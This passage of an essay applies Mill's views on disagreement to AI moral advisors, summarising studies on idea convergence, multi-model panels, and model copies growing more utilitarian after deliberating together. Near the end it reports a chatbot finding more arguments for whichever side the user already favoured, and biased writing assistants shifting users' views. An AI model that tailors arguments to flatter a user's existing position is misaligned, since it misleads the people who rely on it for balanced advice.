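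Mill accepted this point. He expected people to dispute fewer questions as they learned more, and thought this was good on the whole. But he thought they would lose something when their opponents disappeared, and wanted teachers to find a substitute. His example was the Socratic dialogue, which makes a learner face the difficulties of a view that nobody around her rejects.

Whether convergence is welcome depends on what people converge on. When people agree about a fact, such as what a handbook says, it is easy to check whether they are right. It is harder to check a shared judgment that loyalty matters less than fairness, which may reflect only how a few companies trained their models. Researchers cannot distinguish these two kinds of agreement by measuring how much people's final verdicts vary. They could do so by asking people separately what they believe about the facts and how much weight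 they give each reason.

### Several advisors, open disagreement and a first view of one's own

Volkman and Gabriels' proposal of many mentors from different traditions would help most if the mentors made different mistakes. Kumar and colleagues tested a simple version by giving some writers both Claude and ChatGPT, each with its own role, such as raising counterarguments or checking evidence. The similarity of these writers' ideas was 0.737, almost the same as without AI. This is encouraging, but the difference between one assistant and two was not statistically significant, and the experiment does not show whether any benefit came from the second model or from the separate roles. More of the writers with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused.

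Pooling existing models helps only a little. In Russo and colleagues' study, the share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from people's by an average of 25 percentage points for the best single models and 22 for a panel of models. Kim and colleagues asked five models for deliberately varied essays. Together, the essays covered 98% of the arguments that several human writers had made, but only 68% of those that only one writer had made, which are the arguments Mill would have worried most about losing.

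AI advisors that discuss a case together may also shift one another's judgments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The copies discussed the dilemmas for six rounds and were told to work towards a shared judgment. When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to save five, groups rated the harm as more acceptable than single models did. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was less direct, as in flipping a switch.

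Human groups shift in the same direction, and one study attributed this to greater attention to consequences. In the models, the shift came with either less regard for moral rules or more equal concern for strangers, depending on the model. Copies of one model are a poor test of mentors with different outlooks. Still, the result is a reason for advisors to argue in front of the user without settling on a verdict. If they agreed on one first, the user would not see where they had differed, and they might choose a verdict that none of them would have given alone.

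A single model can also present disagreement when asked. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts such as a request to avoid clichés reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, though the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. Russo and colleagues had models answer from sets of values that people often cite on the same topic, which improved the match with human verdicts by 64%. An advisor could use this method to tell the employee how people who disagree with her would see the case. Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them. No model can offer that, but many users have nobody nearby who holds the other view.

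People may not learn much from disagreement without help in resolving it. In another experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people who watched two simulated students disagree about mathematics problems later solved 48% of similar problems alone, not significantly more than the 42% solved by people who had received no help. People who had a tutor as well as the simulated students solved 65%. A moral advisor can act as the tutor on questions of fact, but less easily when two sets of values conflict.

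The simplest remedy is for people to form their own view before they ask AI. Biased AI writing assistants can shift people's views even if they accept none of the suggestions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Naaman, one of the researchers who found this, now writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. Stating a view first does not stop people from converging, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did so and still converged, but it preserves a record of what people thought independently.

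An ethics committee could use that record by collecting written verdicts before any member consults a chatbot, then voting again afterwards. If its members were like the 101 independent voters, the majority would be right 98% of the time in the first vote and 80% in the second, so the committee should have a good reason to let the second vote overrule the first. The employee can also write down her verdict before consulting a chatbot and compare it with her verdict afterwards. She should probably not tell the chatbot her first verdict until it has answered, because Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot found more arguments for whichever side the user already favored.
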